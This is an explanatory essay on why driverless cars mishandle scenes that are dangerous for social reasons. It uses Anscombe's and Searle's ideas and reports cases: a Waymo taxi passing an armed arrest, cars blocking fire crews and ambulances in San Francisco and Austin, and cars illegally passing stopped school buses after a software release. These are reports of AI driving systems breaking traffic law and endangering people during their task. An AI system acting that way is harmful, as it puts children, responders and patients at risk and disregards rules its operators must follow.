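# Recognizing scenes that are dangerous for social rather than physical reasons

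## What makes a scene dangerous for social rather than physical reasons?

A driverless car drives itself, with nobody at the wheel. Several companies run such cars as taxis. The best known, Google's sister company Waymo, was operating in 15 US cities by November 2026 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Some of the most conspicuous failures of driverless cars happened when there was no obstacle in their path. Cars drove into police operations, past school buses that were loading children, and into closed freeway lanes. The danger in those places came from what people were doing and from the rules that applied.

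On a four-lane street at night, three vehicles stand at an angle across two lanes with their lights flashing. A man lies face down on the asphalt. Four people stand some meters from him with pistols in their outstretched hands, and nobody moves. The other two lanes are open, and a car could pass at 20 miles an hour without coming near anyone.

Suppose first that a crew is filming a movie. The man on the ground is an actor and the pistols are props, so a car that passes in the open lane only spoils the take. Now suppose that every position and speed is the same, but the four are police officers arresting a man they believe to be armed. A passing car may carry its passengers through the line of fire, give the suspect cover, or make an officer look away at the wrong moment. In Los Angeles, a Waymo taxi drove into a scene much like this arrest.

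The arrest involves a social hazard, which the film shoot lacks. A social hazard is a danger that depends on people's roles, intentions or rules, and that cannot be identified from the positions and speeds of objects alone. A hazard is social, at least in part, if changing only who the people are, what they intend or which rules apply would change the danger, with all positions and speeds held fixed. No driver, human or machine, can handle both scenes well using only positions and speeds, because identical inputs lead to the same response and the two scenes require different ones.

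Social hazards leave physical traces that a good observer uses, but those traces don't reveal the danger by themselves. A film set, for example, usually has cameras, lamps on stands and a bored crew, but the observer has to know what a film crew is before the lamps are evidence of anything. "Social" describes how the danger arises, and the harm can still be bodily, as it is when a bullet hits someone.

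Safety engineers already define "hazard" broadly enough to include social dangers. In a 2017 presentation, SAE International, the engineering society that maintains the standard vocabulary of automated driving, defined a loss as an unplanned event that injures people or damages property. It defined a hazard as a state of the system that leads to a loss when outside conditions are at their worst. A car in a line of fire is in such a state before anyone shoots, and so is a car parked across the doors of a fire station, even though nothing is about to hit it.

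### Brute facts and institutional facts

*On Brute Facts* (Anscombe, 1958) gives an example with the same structure as the arrest and the film shoot, in which identical events amount to different things in different contexts. A customer orders potatoes, and the grocer delivers them and sends a bill. Anscombe argues that, given the institution of buying and selling, owing the money consists in nothing beyond those facts. But if the same order, delivery and bill were part of an amateur film, there would be no sale and no debt, even if the customer ate the potatoes afterwards.

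For Anscombe, a fact is brute only relative to another fact. That someone carted potatoes to the house and left them there is brute relative to the fact that the grocer supplied them, which is in turn brute relative to the fact that the customer owes the grocer for them. Descriptions of a street scene can be related in the same way: a man lies on the ground with pistols pointed at him, officers are arresting him, and the street is closed to traffic for now. In the right circumstances, each description is true because of the one before it. A driver who recognizes only the first has made no mistake about what they observed, but has missed the arrest and the closure.

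"The right circumstances" are hard to specify. Anscombe argues that nobody can fully list the circumstances that would spoil a description, because for every special context one can imagine a further one that changes the description again. A film shoot makes drawn pistols harmless, but if an actor on the ground then has a real heart attack, an ambulance needs room in the street. She says people manage without the list because exceptional circumstances "do not come into consideration without reason". Anscombe was writing about descriptions and did not have machines in mind, but her point applies directly to any plan to handle such scenes by writing a rule and adding exceptions as they turn up. The exceptions do not run out, so handling these scenes well depends on noticing when there is reason to look for one.

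Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, turned the relative distinction into a division between two classes of fact. Brute facts, such as the distance from the earth to the sun, exist without any human institution, though people need language to state them. Institutional facts, such as a piece of paper being a five-dollar bill, exist only within systems of rules, which typically have the form "X counts as Y in context C". X is the thing as physics might describe it, Y is the status people give it, and C is the setting in which the status holds.

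In *Social Ontology* (2006), Searle describes a community that builds a wall around its dwellings. At first the wall keeps people out because it is hard to climb, but over the years it decays into a line of stones that anyone could step across. The line can still keep people out, but only because they accept it as a boundary. Searle calls this a status function. The status carries rights, duties and permissions, which he calls deontic powers, and these give people reasons to act regardless of what they want.

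Police tape is like Searle's line of stones in that it marks a boundary without physically stopping anyone from crossing it. Searle also points out that his formula, "X counts as Y", can be applied repeatedly, with the Y of one step becoming the X of the next. A certain person counts as a police officer, tape that the officer strings across a street counts as closing it, and driving through the tape then counts as entering a closed scene. A car that detects a thin flexible strip at bumper height has identified the physical object correctly, but it also needs to recognize that the tape closes the street.

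A stop arm is a small red sign on a hinged bracket that swings out from the side of a school bus. When the bus has stopped on a public road to pick up or drop off pupils, the extended sign counts as an order to stop, even for some drivers several lanes away whose path it does not block. It does not count as an order when a mechanic swings it out in the depot to oil the hinge.

The meaning of a raised hand depends almost entirely on context. A flat palm may be an officer's order to halt, a pedestrian's thanks or an attempt to hail the taxi. It may also be a picture, as on a crossing signal. In the California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook*, a flashing raised hand on that signal means pedestrians should not start across. It does not apply to drivers, who must still yield to anyone in the crossing. Interpreting the gesture requires working out who is making it, what authority they have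 and whom it is meant for.

Searle also distinguishes regulative rules, which govern an activity that could exist without them, from constitutive rules, which create the activity. Driving on the right is one of his examples of a regulative rule, since people could drive without it. The rules of chess are constitutive because chess would not exist without them. Road law contains both kinds. A speed limit is regulative, and a programmer can write it as a maximum value. The rule that makes a plate on a bus count as an order is constitutive, and a car has to establish that such an order is in force before it can apply any instruction about obeying it.

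A machine may not need to understand a social scene to avoid its dangers. Searle says his dog can watch a man carry a ball across a line but cannot see him score a touchdown, although the same light reaches the dog's eyes and Searle's. On his view, this would still be true if the dog were trained to bark whenever a man with a ball crossed a line. Even if he is right, a passenger in a driverless car has little interest in whether the software sees an arrest *as* an arrest, provided that the car keeps away from it. The practical worry, which is Anscombe's, is that the trained dog will bark wrongly in odd cases, such as a practice session or a play the referee has already whistled dead, and nobody can list these cases in advance.

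"Social hazard" has to be a wider category than "hazard that rests on an institutional fact", because it must cover bare intentions as well as roles and rules. The suspect's intention to shoot is not an institutional fact. No rule creates it, and Searle counts people's states of mind among the features of the world that exist regardless of what observers think of them. He also treats a wolf pack's hunt as a social fact, though no institution is involved.

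### Four kinds of social hazard

Some scenes are dangerous because of how people are behaving, as in an armed arrest, a robbery or a street fight. Often there is no warning sign, so the driver has to work out what the people are doing, what they are likely to do next and how far the trouble could spread. The evidence is their posture, spacing and weapons, and the behavior of everyone else, such as other drivers turning round. Uniforms also help. Searle counts them among "status indicators", visible tokens that people need because nothing in a person's body shows that he or she is a police officer. But a man with a knife wears no such token, so the driver has to judge what he is about to do from his conduct.

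Some dangers are marked by convention, and the school bus is the standard case. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a bus in Austin, Texas, with strobing red lights and two stop arms on the driver's side. Texas law requires drivers who approach a stopped school bus showing its stop signals to stop and stay stopped. Driverless cars have repeatedly failed to do so.

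The convention of signaling from a stopped bus is meant to leave a driver with much less to work out than at an arrest. The driver needs to know that the signals are on, that they apply to traffic in his or her own lane, and that they apply until the bus driver switches them off. The driver doesn't need to see a child or guess whether one is about to run out from in front of the bus. This works only if drivers have already learned the marker, which is one reason to use the same markers everywhere. The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968) gives easier international traffic and greater safety as its grounds for adopting uniform rules.

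**Harm done by obstructing other people's work.** A car that blocks an ambulance may endanger someone several streets away who is waiting for that ambulance, even if the car's own passengers are safe. Similarly, a fire hose across the street may be only a low bump to the car, but it carries the firefighters' water. The driver must infer what the emergency crew is trying to do and what space they will need in the next minute, which may differ from the space they occupy now. For example, the City of San José's *Road safety around emergency vehicles* warns motorists that emergency vehicles sometimes use the wrong side of the street, so an oncoming fire engine may be about to take a lane that looks irrelevant to it.

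A stationary car can also be a hazard when it obstructs others, so a system can't rely on stopping whenever it is in doubt, even though that is the easiest answer to every other problem in this field. A cautious system that stops for both film shoots and arrests will sometimes stop in front of an ambulance.

**Human directives that override standing rules.** A human directive is an instruction that a person gives on the spot by gesture, voice, sign or the placement of a vehicle. The California Highway Patrol's *Traffic Control Laws* lists the tasks of officers directing traffic, which include regulating cross traffic, controlling turns, detouring vehicles where necessary and securing safe passage for emergency vehicles. Much of this involves sending drivers where the signs and signals would not.

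Traffic rules in several places let an official's directions override signs and signals. Under the San Luis Obispo Municipal Code's *Obedience required*, drivers must obey traffic signs and signals unless a police officer or another authorized person directs otherwise. *Chapter 10.08* of another Californian municipal code says police officers ordinarily direct traffic in conformity with the traffic laws, but in a fire or other emergency they may direct it as conditions require, regardless of those laws. The same chapter has a section on unauthorized direction of traffic. San José tells motorists to follow the officer or firefighter even when the directions conflict with signs, signals or the law.

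So the driver has to infer more here than in any of the other cases: whether this person has authority, whether the gesture is meant for this car, what the person wants the driver to do, and which standing rule the gesture suspends and for how long. A provision on firefighters in the 2007 edition of the California Code follows Searle's formula almost exactly. Wilfully ignoring a firefighter's lawful signal is an offense when the firefighter is wearing the service's badge or insignia and is protecting the crew and its equipment in the course of duty. In Searle's terms, the badge establishes the firefighter's status, and the duty is the context in which it applies. An off-duty firefighter waving from the sidewalk meets neither condition.

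Searle makes two further points in *Human Social Reality and Language* that help explain why directives are awkward for a machine that measures things. The first is that a statement is supposed to match the world, while an order is supposed to get someone to change it. When an officer waves cars into a lane, the lane may be no freer than before, even though the wave may look like information about which lane is free. The second is that people can confer a status without any rule behind it, by agreeing to treat someone as the boss. At a road accident, for example, a bystander starts waving cars round the wreck and drivers comply, though the bystander may have no legal authority. A driver who obeys only officials will be stuck there, but obeying anyone who waves leaves a driver open to pranks.

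Real scenes mix these kinds. At an arrest, for example, the officers may also have parked a patrol car across the lane, which is a directive, and an ambulance may be on its way.

### Borderline cases

A flooded street is a physical hazard, however badly cars cope with it, because the water would be just as deep if everyone's role and every rule changed. The depth of brown water at night is very hard to judge, but that difficulty doesn't make the danger social. Other drivers turning back would be useful evidence of the danger, and a barrier across the road would be a conventional marker of it, but the danger would still be physical.

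When a power failure darkens a traffic signal, the hazard is social because the rule for crossing changes while the road and the approaching cars stay the same. California drivers must treat a dead signal as a stop sign facing every direction, so the danger depends on whether the driver on the cross street knows and follows this rule. A driver who doesn't notice that the signal is dark may drive straight through. Once an officer steps into the intersection to direct traffic, drivers have to respond to a person's directions instead.

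A construction closure can be dangerous for both physical and social reasons. According to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California, on November 5, 2026. Waymo told Paoletto that there were no injuries or collisions, but the state's Department of Motor Vehicles still barred the company from California's freeways, citing repeated incursions into construction zones. Behind the cones there may be a trench, which is a physical danger. There may also be workers who step into the lane without looking because they believe it is closed. Their reliance on the closure makes the lane dangerous even if the cones are far enough apart for a car to pass between them.

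The Department also cited an incident on Highway 280 in San Francisco in which the danger was entirely social. A Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol officers who were running a traffic break, a maneuver in which patrol cars slow or hold back all the traffic behind them. The road ahead of the patrol cars looks emptier than the road behind them, and so looks safer by any physical measure.

A funeral procession is the weakest candidate. In many US states, cars in an escorted procession may follow the leader through a red light. A driver there who enters the junction on green can hit a procession car that was allowed to be there. That hazard is fully social, marked by little more than headlights and perhaps a small flag. Where processions must stop at red lights, cutting into one is rude, but rudeness alone is not a danger, so it falls outside the definition.

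### How a driverless car drives

An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that do the driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) applies the term to Levels 3 to 5 of its automation scale, where the system performs the complete driving task. Cruise control and lane-keeping aids are at lower levels because a person is still driving. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system prompts them.

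Waymo describes its system as Level 4, which the NTSB explains as meaning that the car handles all of the driving without human intervention, but only in certain areas or conditions. A geofence, a boundary drawn on a map, often sets the area. If something fails, the system should bring the car to a safe stop without anyone in the car having to take over. But whether a stop is safe can depend on who needs the road, as in the case of the ambulance.

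Remote assistance is information or advice that a person elsewhere sends to a driverless car, which still drives itself. If that person steers the car instead, it is called remote driving. According to an interview in the SAE magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), a car that depends on remote driving is Level 3.

An ADS traditionally works in three successive stages. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, each with a type, position and speed. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning computes a path that avoids all those estimated positions, obeys the traffic rules in the software and makes progress toward the destination. Some newer systems perform all three tasks in one large neural network.

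Searle observed that people who grow up among cars see them as cars, and have to make an effort to see them as masses of metal moving in straight lines. The chain of perception, prediction and planning starts with the metal and the lines, and has to build up whatever else it needs. In a simple version of the chain, perception represents the arrest as three stationary vehicles, four standing pedestrians and one lying down. Prediction correctly has them all staying where they are for the moment. Planning finds two open lanes with room to spare and sends the car through at 20 miles an hour, as it would past the film crew.

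## What happened when driverless cars entered police and emergency scenes?

### An arrest in Los Angeles

At about 3:40 a.m. in late November 2025, a Waymo taxi carrying a passenger drove through the scene of an arrest at First Street and Broadway in downtown Los Angeles, according to ABC7's *Waymo self-driving taxi takes passenger through active police scene in downtown LA* (2025). Officers had been chasing a stolen vehicle and were arresting its driver with their guns drawn. The taxi slowed down, signaled a turn and seemed to pause beside the suspect, in front of the officers.

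A bystander's video, as described by Carscoops, shows a truck just off the road on the oncoming side with its driver's door open. The suspect lies face down next to it while officers hold him at gunpoint. Several police cruisers with lights and sirens on block the intersection, and the Waymo taxi turns left past the truck. Police1's *Bystander video shows Waymo obliviously driving through LAPD standoff* reports that officers gave instructions for the car to leave the scene, and that it continued through the intersection with its right turn signal on. Vince (2025), in *Self-Driving Waymo Taxi Enters LAPD Standoff Scene*, noted that the suspect raised his head to look at it. After the taxi left, the officers moved in and took him into custody, and nobody was hurt.

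*Waymo driverless taxi takes passenger into apparent police standoff* (El-Bawab, Stone and Looft, 2025) gives accounts from Waymo and the Los Angeles Police Department. Waymo's spokesperson said the taxi came upon a street blocked by police vehicles, then turned into an area that was still open and that other vehicles were using. The spokesperson said it was near the scene for "no more than 15 seconds". The police agreed that officers closed the road only after the taxi came through, and said the taxi had not affected their tactics.

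If Waymo's account is right, the car detected the police vehicles, at least as something blocking one street, and found a way around them. It apparently did not identify the open road beside them as a place to avoid too. This is an inference from a short statement and a bystander's video, and confirming it would require the car's log.

It is harder to tell why the car slowed. It may have been reacting to the man lying close to the lane. Slowing would be sensible if he had collapsed, but here it kept the passenger in the line of fire for longer. The car may instead have been responding to the officers' shouts or to something else, and the video doesn't show which.

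Waymo's point about the other traffic is fair. No barrier closed the road that the taxi took, and some human drivers were using it too, though they may have passed earlier or farther away; Waymo did not say when or where they passed. But without a barrier, the danger was difficult to recognize because the only evidence of it was what the people next to the road were doing.

The police department had a 24-hour hotline for coordinating with Waymo. But 15 seconds was too little time for anyone to phone the company, explain the arrest and have the car kept away, so the car had to recognize the danger itself.

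Reports disagree on the day of the arrest, but Friday, November 28 is the best supported date. El-Bawab and colleagues, writing on Wednesday, December 3, cited Waymo for "early Friday" and placed the event in the previous week. Vince gives Monday but cites ABC7, which reported that the video went online that day, so Vince probably mistook the day of posting for the day of the arrest. Radio Big Boy's *Driverless Cab Drives Past Police Standoff While Suspect Is On The Ground* (2025) gives Sunday, November 30, and the source of that date is unclear.

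### The San Francisco fire department's reports

San Francisco's firefighters had been recording encounters with driverless cars since at least January 2023. Waymo and General Motors' Cruise were then running such cars in the city, and in August the California Public Utilities Commission was about to vote on whether both could charge for rides throughout the city at all hours. Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023), in *CPUC Status Conference*, told the commission on August 7 that the fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference that year. By the next day the total was 55, according to Mission Local (2023). In June the department had renamed these reports from "Unusual Occurrence" to "Autonomous Vehicle Incident" reports.

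The true number of incidents is uncertain. Neither company disclosed how often its cars had impeded first responders, so the city could count only the incidents people reported to it. Firefighters wrote the reports, usually without the company's account of what happened. According to Mission Local's coverage of the August 7 hearing, city officials conceded that reports gathered this way were often incomplete or duplicated. The 55 reports are good evidence of the kinds of incidents that happened, but not of how often they happened.

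Nicholson and colleagues sorted the incidents into five types. In two, cars stopped in the wrong place, either on a crew's route to an emergency or in front of a fire station. In the other three, cars kept driving when they should not have, and entered fire scenes, hit or nearly hit firefighters or equipment, or moved unpredictably nearby. Making the cars stop more readily near flashing lights would probably reduce intrusions but block more fire engines.

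In the clearest intrusion, on January 22, 2023, a Cruise car on Hayes Street kept advancing toward firefighters and their hoses while they fought a fire. A firefighter shouted at it twice and banged a fist on its hood, but it stopped only after a firefighter smashed its window. The car's sensors had plenty to detect, including people standing in the road. A human driver would also have understood the shouting and banging as a demand to stop, whatever they made of the fire.

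On August 5 a Waymo car parked between a fire engine and a burning car near the Legion of Honor, an art museum. The crew fighting the fire had to walk around it with a hose full of pressurized water. The firefighter who reported the incident wrote that this "impacted our suppression efforts negatively", one of the few direct statements in these reports that a car made the work itself harder. Crews leave the space between the engine and the fire empty because they need it, but a system that searches for unoccupied road can easily classify it as a good place to stop.

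On May 9, a Waymo car stopped behind a fire truck that was backing into its station on Webster Street with its lights flashing. A firefighter pounded on the car's window, which came down, and spoke to a Waymo attendant over the intercom. The attendant said the firefighter had no way to move the car, and the attendant could not move it either. The window rolled up while they were still talking. The truck eventually drove around the block so that the car could get out of the way.

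Mission Local picked out about a dozen more, and the table gives nine of them.

| Date in 2023 | Company | What the car did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 21 | Waymo | Turned in front of a fire engine that was using its lights and siren, then stopped | It moved about a minute later |
| May 4 | Not named | Blocked the exit of Station 36 during a call | Firefighters could not shift it; it rolled off as they backed their truck inside |
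| June 5 | Waymo | Blocked Engine 2 in its station during a serious call | It took over two minutes to move |
| June 7 | Waymo | Blocked Engine 2 again | Switching the car to manual mode took over eight minutes |
| July 14 | Cruise | Blocked both places where a truck could set its ladder at a burning, fully occupied apartment building | The truck waited 30 seconds and the car did not move |
| January 24 | Cruise | Stopped on a hose, between firefighters and their engine | Reaching an operator took several minutes, and moving the car took several more |
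| May 9 | Cruise | Ran over several lengths of hose | Several thousand dollars of damage |
| June 12 | Cruise | Drove toward a firefighter who was guiding a reversing engine | The firefighter got out of the way, and the unguided engine hit a parked car |
| July 26 | Cruise | Stopped right next to an engine at a fire | It stayed for about 30 minutes |

The reports that Mission Local singled out describe lost time, damaged equipment and distracted firefighters, but none mentions an injury or a death. Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson told the commission that "it is not our job to babysit their vehicles".

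The day with the most reported incidents was March 21, when windstorms felled a record number of trees. That day, two Cruise cars drove through caution tape on Clay Street, caught fallen transit wires on their roofs, and continued uphill until the tension in the wires stopped them. The wires were dead, but the firefighter who reported the incident noted that live ones would have been much more dangerous. Storms produce the scenes that these cars handled worst and leave fire crews with the least time to deal with the cars, so an average over ordinary days would understate the problem.

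### The mass shooting in Austin

Nobody had time to warn Waymo in Los Angeles. On March 1, 2026, several Waymo cars obstructed the response to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, even though the city had sent a warning.

A gunman opened fire at Buford's, a bar on West Sixth Street, at 1:58 a.m. He killed three people and injured 15, according to The Texas Tribune. EMS World (2026) reports that a paramedic and a police officer who patrolled the bar district together in a small off-road vehicle arrived within 57 seconds and began treating patients. Police shot the gunman dead at 2:03. The ambulance that took away the first patient arrived at 2:09 and left at 2:14.

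A Waymo official confirmed to Axios that someone near the shooting had ordered a ride (*Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*). The car came up Nueces Street, about a block and a half from the bar. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that the car had reached a blocked road and was trying to make a U-turn (*Austin 6th Street shooting*). It stopped sideways across the street with an ambulance behind it.

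Roger Patterson, a commander in the local ambulance service, told a council meeting that the car blocked the ambulance "approximately eight minutes later", The Austin Chronicle reported. If he was counting from the first emergency call, that was at about 2:06. The gunman was already down, but no patient had yet left by ambulance.

Fox News described footage in which the car inched forward, stopped and moved again while bystanders shouted at it. A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the video. Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) reported that the officer scanned a QR code on the car's side to contact Waymo's staff, turned off the automated driving and drove the car into a nearby parking garage.

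Turning round was a reasonable response to a blocked road, but the car stopped partway through its U-turn and stayed there, blocking most of the street. Waymo told CBS News (*Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*) that the car had begun the turn immediately to clear the way. But the officer found a way off the street, using the garage. The car either did not treat the situation as urgent enough to look for an unusual way out or was not free to use one. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of autonomous systems, told Axios that people are very good at muddling through novel situations and that machine learning is at its worst in them.

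Accounts differ on how long the car was in the way. The Texas Tribune found from the video that the officer cleared it within a minute and a half of arriving. FOX 7 Austin reported about two minutes, and police officials later said "a few minutes", according to Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026). These figures don't measure the ambulance's delay, because it turned round and took another route instead of waiting for the street to clear. Its delay was the extra time that route took.

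In the first days, this looked like an incident with one car. Eight weeks later, on April 29, officials told a joint meeting of two council committees about a second, larger obstruction. The City of Austin's agenda, *April 29, 2026 Public Safety Committee Special Called Meeting* (2026), lists speakers from the police, fire and ambulance services. Waymo did not attend, but it said it had already given city and state officials a detailed, confidential account.

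A few minutes after the blockage on Nueces Street, firefighters had set up an ambulance corridor between Sixth and Seventh Streets. They then found four to five Waymo cars stacked up at Sixth and Guadalupe, with ambulances backing up behind them. Matt Holmes, a fire department battalion chief, said that firefighters and police officers used hand signals to direct the cars to continue south. They kept signaling for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light, but the cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote assistance staff.

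Officials did not explain why the cars stayed put, though the cars could presumably detect the people signaling and the light changing. The crowd may have been the reason. At the same meeting, officials showed video of another Waymo car that had frozen because of all the people on foot, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles*. A driving system that waits for every pedestrian to clear its path can wait indefinitely on a street full of people running from a bar. If the crowd also held up the cars at Guadalupe, the cars may not have recognized the hand signals, or may have recognized them and still classified the way ahead as unsafe. Austin's police had complained for years that driverless cars struggle with human traffic control, which makes the first explanation more plausible.

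Most of the cars should not have been there. Austin emails driverless car companies to ask them to keep their vehicles out of the area within 1,000 feet of any major emergency for at least an hour. A car a block and a half from the bar would almost certainly have been inside that area. But Patterson said the area Waymo actually closed to its cars was "significantly smaller". Even halving the radius would cut the area by three quarters.

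The timing is disputed. Paige Ellis, who chairs the council's mobility committee, told FOX 7 Austin that companies took about half an hour after the dispatchers' notice to put the restriction in place. Waymo replied that it set up initial avoidance zones as soon as it learned of the incident from the city, and expanded them when the city's information made the scale clearer. The two accounts could both be true if Ellis meant the full-sized zone and Waymo meant the first, smaller one. Either way, the larger zone came too late for the car on Nueces Street. Waymo says it has since changed its rules for significant events to match or exceed what the city asks for.

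City officials concluded, on reasonable evidence, that the car on Nueces Street did not affect patient care. The day after the shooting, Robert Luckritz, the chief of the ambulance service, said that responders were on the scene within 57 seconds, so he did not believe the car had affected patients' outcomes. Those responders were the paramedic and the officer in the off-road vehicle, who were already in the district. The conclusion is narrow because it depends on Austin having stationed other help close by. In a place without such a team, the ambulance behind the Waymo car might have been the first help to arrive.

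Luckritz also spoke eight weeks before the public heard about Sixth and Guadalupe, where several cars held up more than one ambulance for longer. The Chronicle reported the finding of no effect only for "the initial blockage on Nueces." Measuring the effect of the Sixth and Guadalupe blockage would require the arrival and departure times of each ambulance behind the cars. EMS World's summary says the last patient left at 2:47 a.m. and also 22 minutes after the first shots, which cannot both be right.

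The public record still focuses on the viral video. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms and near misses involving AI, added the event in June 2026. The description in its entry, *Incident 1543* (2026), covers only the car on Nueces Street, although one of the four linked news reports has a headline about as many as five cars. A count of obstructed ambulances based on such descriptions would miss the worse half of this event.

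### The car on the fire hose

Holmes told the same meeting that a Waymo car entered a fire scene in October 2025 and backed over a hose line. The car got stuck when the line filled with pressurized water.

An empty fire hose lies nearly flat, but it becomes thick and stiff when firefighters fill it with water. The obstacle the car encountered therefore changed within a short time, because the firefighters intended to use the hose. A driver who knows what a hose is for would expect it to fill. Holmes said that the incident compromised both the firefighters' tactics and their safety.

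Hoses had appeared in the San Francisco reports more than two years before the Austin case, so it is hard to treat that case as a surprise. California law forbids driving over a hose under a fire department's supervision, as Nicholson and colleagues reminded the commission in 2023. Holmes said that Austin's fire department had offered to lay out hose lines and stage intersections with hand signals so Waymo could practice, but that the company had not accepted.

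### Machine errors and human errors

The automated system itself appears to have made the driving errors in these cases. Neither Waymo nor the police suggested, in their accounts of the Los Angeles arrest, that a remote worker sent the taxi past the guns. The police had left the road open, but they had only just stopped the suspect. On Hayes Street a car kept advancing toward firefighters and their hoses, and at the October 2025 fire another car backed over a hose line, both of which any attentive driver would have avoided.

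Human staff made some of the delays worse. When San Francisco officials and the companies reviewed a sample of incidents in 2023, both companies cited mistakes by their remote assistance staff. One firefighter described the Waymo employee on the line on June 5 as "flustered". Other delays came from how the companies had set up their operations. The attendant on Webster Street may have done nothing wrong, since Waymo had apparently given neither the attendant nor the firefighter a way to move the car.

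Responsibility in Austin was more divided. The software left a car across Nueces Street and failed to follow hand signals at Guadalupe. Waymo set a smaller zone than the city expected, and it says it relied on incomplete information from the city. A better driving system would have helped at both intersections, but a larger zone set within a few minutes might have kept most of the cars away even without it.

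First responders have become better at removing the cars. In June 2023 it took more than eight minutes to put the Waymo car outside Engine 2's station into manual mode. In 2026 the Austin officer drove one away within about 90 seconds. Jay Blazek Crossley, who runs a Texas group that campaigns on transportation safety, told The Texas Tribune that police had no such system four years earlier. The comparison rests on two incidents, and the faster removal also means that police now do work the company used to do. Body camera footage reported by DeLatte (2026) in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* shows that a deputy constable had to drive away an empty Waymo car that was blocking crews after a fatal gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building.

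Whether the cars have improved is disputed. In 2026, officials in San Francisco and Austin told federal regulators in a private meeting that Waymo's performance around emergencies had been getting better and then got worse, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*, which draws on Wired's reporting. The officials deal with the cars every week, but their account is not a measurement, and a growing fleet would produce more incidents even if each car drove as well as before.

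The federal regulator has since sided with first responders. On July 8, 2026, Jonathan Morrison, the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wrote to driverless car developers about what NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* calls "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Morrison listed cars that drove into active scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. He called this a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a system that works as designed but whose design is inadequate. He also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. Companies had until the end of the month to explain how they would fix the problem, but as of mid-July NHTSA had not opened a formal safety investigation, according to Axios' *Waymo called on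 the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026).

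## Why did driverless cars keep passing stopped school buses?

Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses in Austin at least 26 times between August 2025 and March 2026, and more cases came to light in Atlanta. Yet a stopped school bus should be one of the easier social hazards for a machine, because its signals leave a driver little to work out.

All 50 states and the District of Columbia require traffic in both directions to stop for a school bus on a two-lane road without a median (Education Week, 2026). State rules differ for wider roads and roads with medians.

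Texas law requires drivers to stay stopped for a school bus, which protects children they can't see. A child who lives across the street often crosses in front of the bus, which hides the child from drivers coming up behind. A second child may follow seconds later. The road ahead may therefore look empty for most of the stop, but drivers must still wait. Other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses from 2014 to 2023, according to a NHTSA statement in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

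### The Atlanta maneuver

The case that drew federal attention happened in Atlanta on September 22, 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened investigation PE25013, describes it. The bus had its red lights flashing, its stop arm out on the left and its crossing control arm out in front. A crossing control arm is a long rod that swings forward from the bumper so that children walk far enough ahead for the bus driver to see them. A Waymo car with no safety driver approached the right side of the bus from a side street.

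The car stopped at first. Then it turned briefly right to clear the bus's right front corner, left across the front of the bus, and further left to drive down the road past the bus's whole left side. On the way it passed the crossing control arm, close to students getting off on the right, and then the stop arm.

Waymo gave its account to KXAN, an Austin television station whose report appears in NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. The company said that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children. The claim about visibility is plausible for the start of the maneuver, because a school bus carries its stop arm on the left and its red lights face forward and backward. It is much less convincing for the rest, because the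 car crossed in front of the bus, where the forward lights should have been in view, and then drove right past the stop arm. Even from the side street, children climbing down from a yellow bus were a strong hint that its signals were on.

NHTSA had one report when it opened the investigation on October 17. It judged that similar incidents had very probably happened before, partly because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week. Records from Austin soon confirmed that they had.

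### The defect that Waymo reported

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed on December 10. Waymo owns the whole fleet and had already replaced the software by the time it filed, so nobody had to bring a car to a garage.

The defect affected cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus with its signals on. They drove on before the bus driver had switched off the lights or pulled in the stop arm. The cars had detected the bus and begun to respond correctly, but another part of the software overrode that response.

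The override came from a feature Waymo designed to keep its ADS from impeding priority vehicles, a group that includes public buses and school buses. The feature addresses a real problem, as the blocked ambulance in Austin showed.

With this feature, the car yielded to the school bus and waited while the system estimated what the drivers around it intended to do. From that estimate, the system determined that the car might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove past the bus to get out of that vehicle's way.

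Waymo's cars had carried the feature for some time without behaving like this. The problem began with a software release dated August 20, 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September. The release changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do, and the new predictions led it to determine wrongly that the car was in the way. Waymo does not explain in the form what the predictions got wrong, such as whether the system expected the bus to pull out. A driver who understood that the bus had stopped to load children would not have made this mistake, because a waiting car can't hold up a bus that isn't about to leave.

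Each of the software's two rules is sensible alone. A car should stay stopped when a school bus has its stop arm out, and it should get out of the way of a working vehicle. The second rule has an obvious exception when the working vehicle is a bus with its stop arm out, but the software did not reliably apply it. This is the difficulty Anscombe described, and here the exception is an ordinary one that comes up every school morning.

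Waymo updated its software so that moving out of the way no longer takes priority over staying still for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo also mentions other improvements around school buses but does not describe them, and it does not say that it corrected the predictions. With this fix, the car stays still only if the system has recognized that the signals are on.

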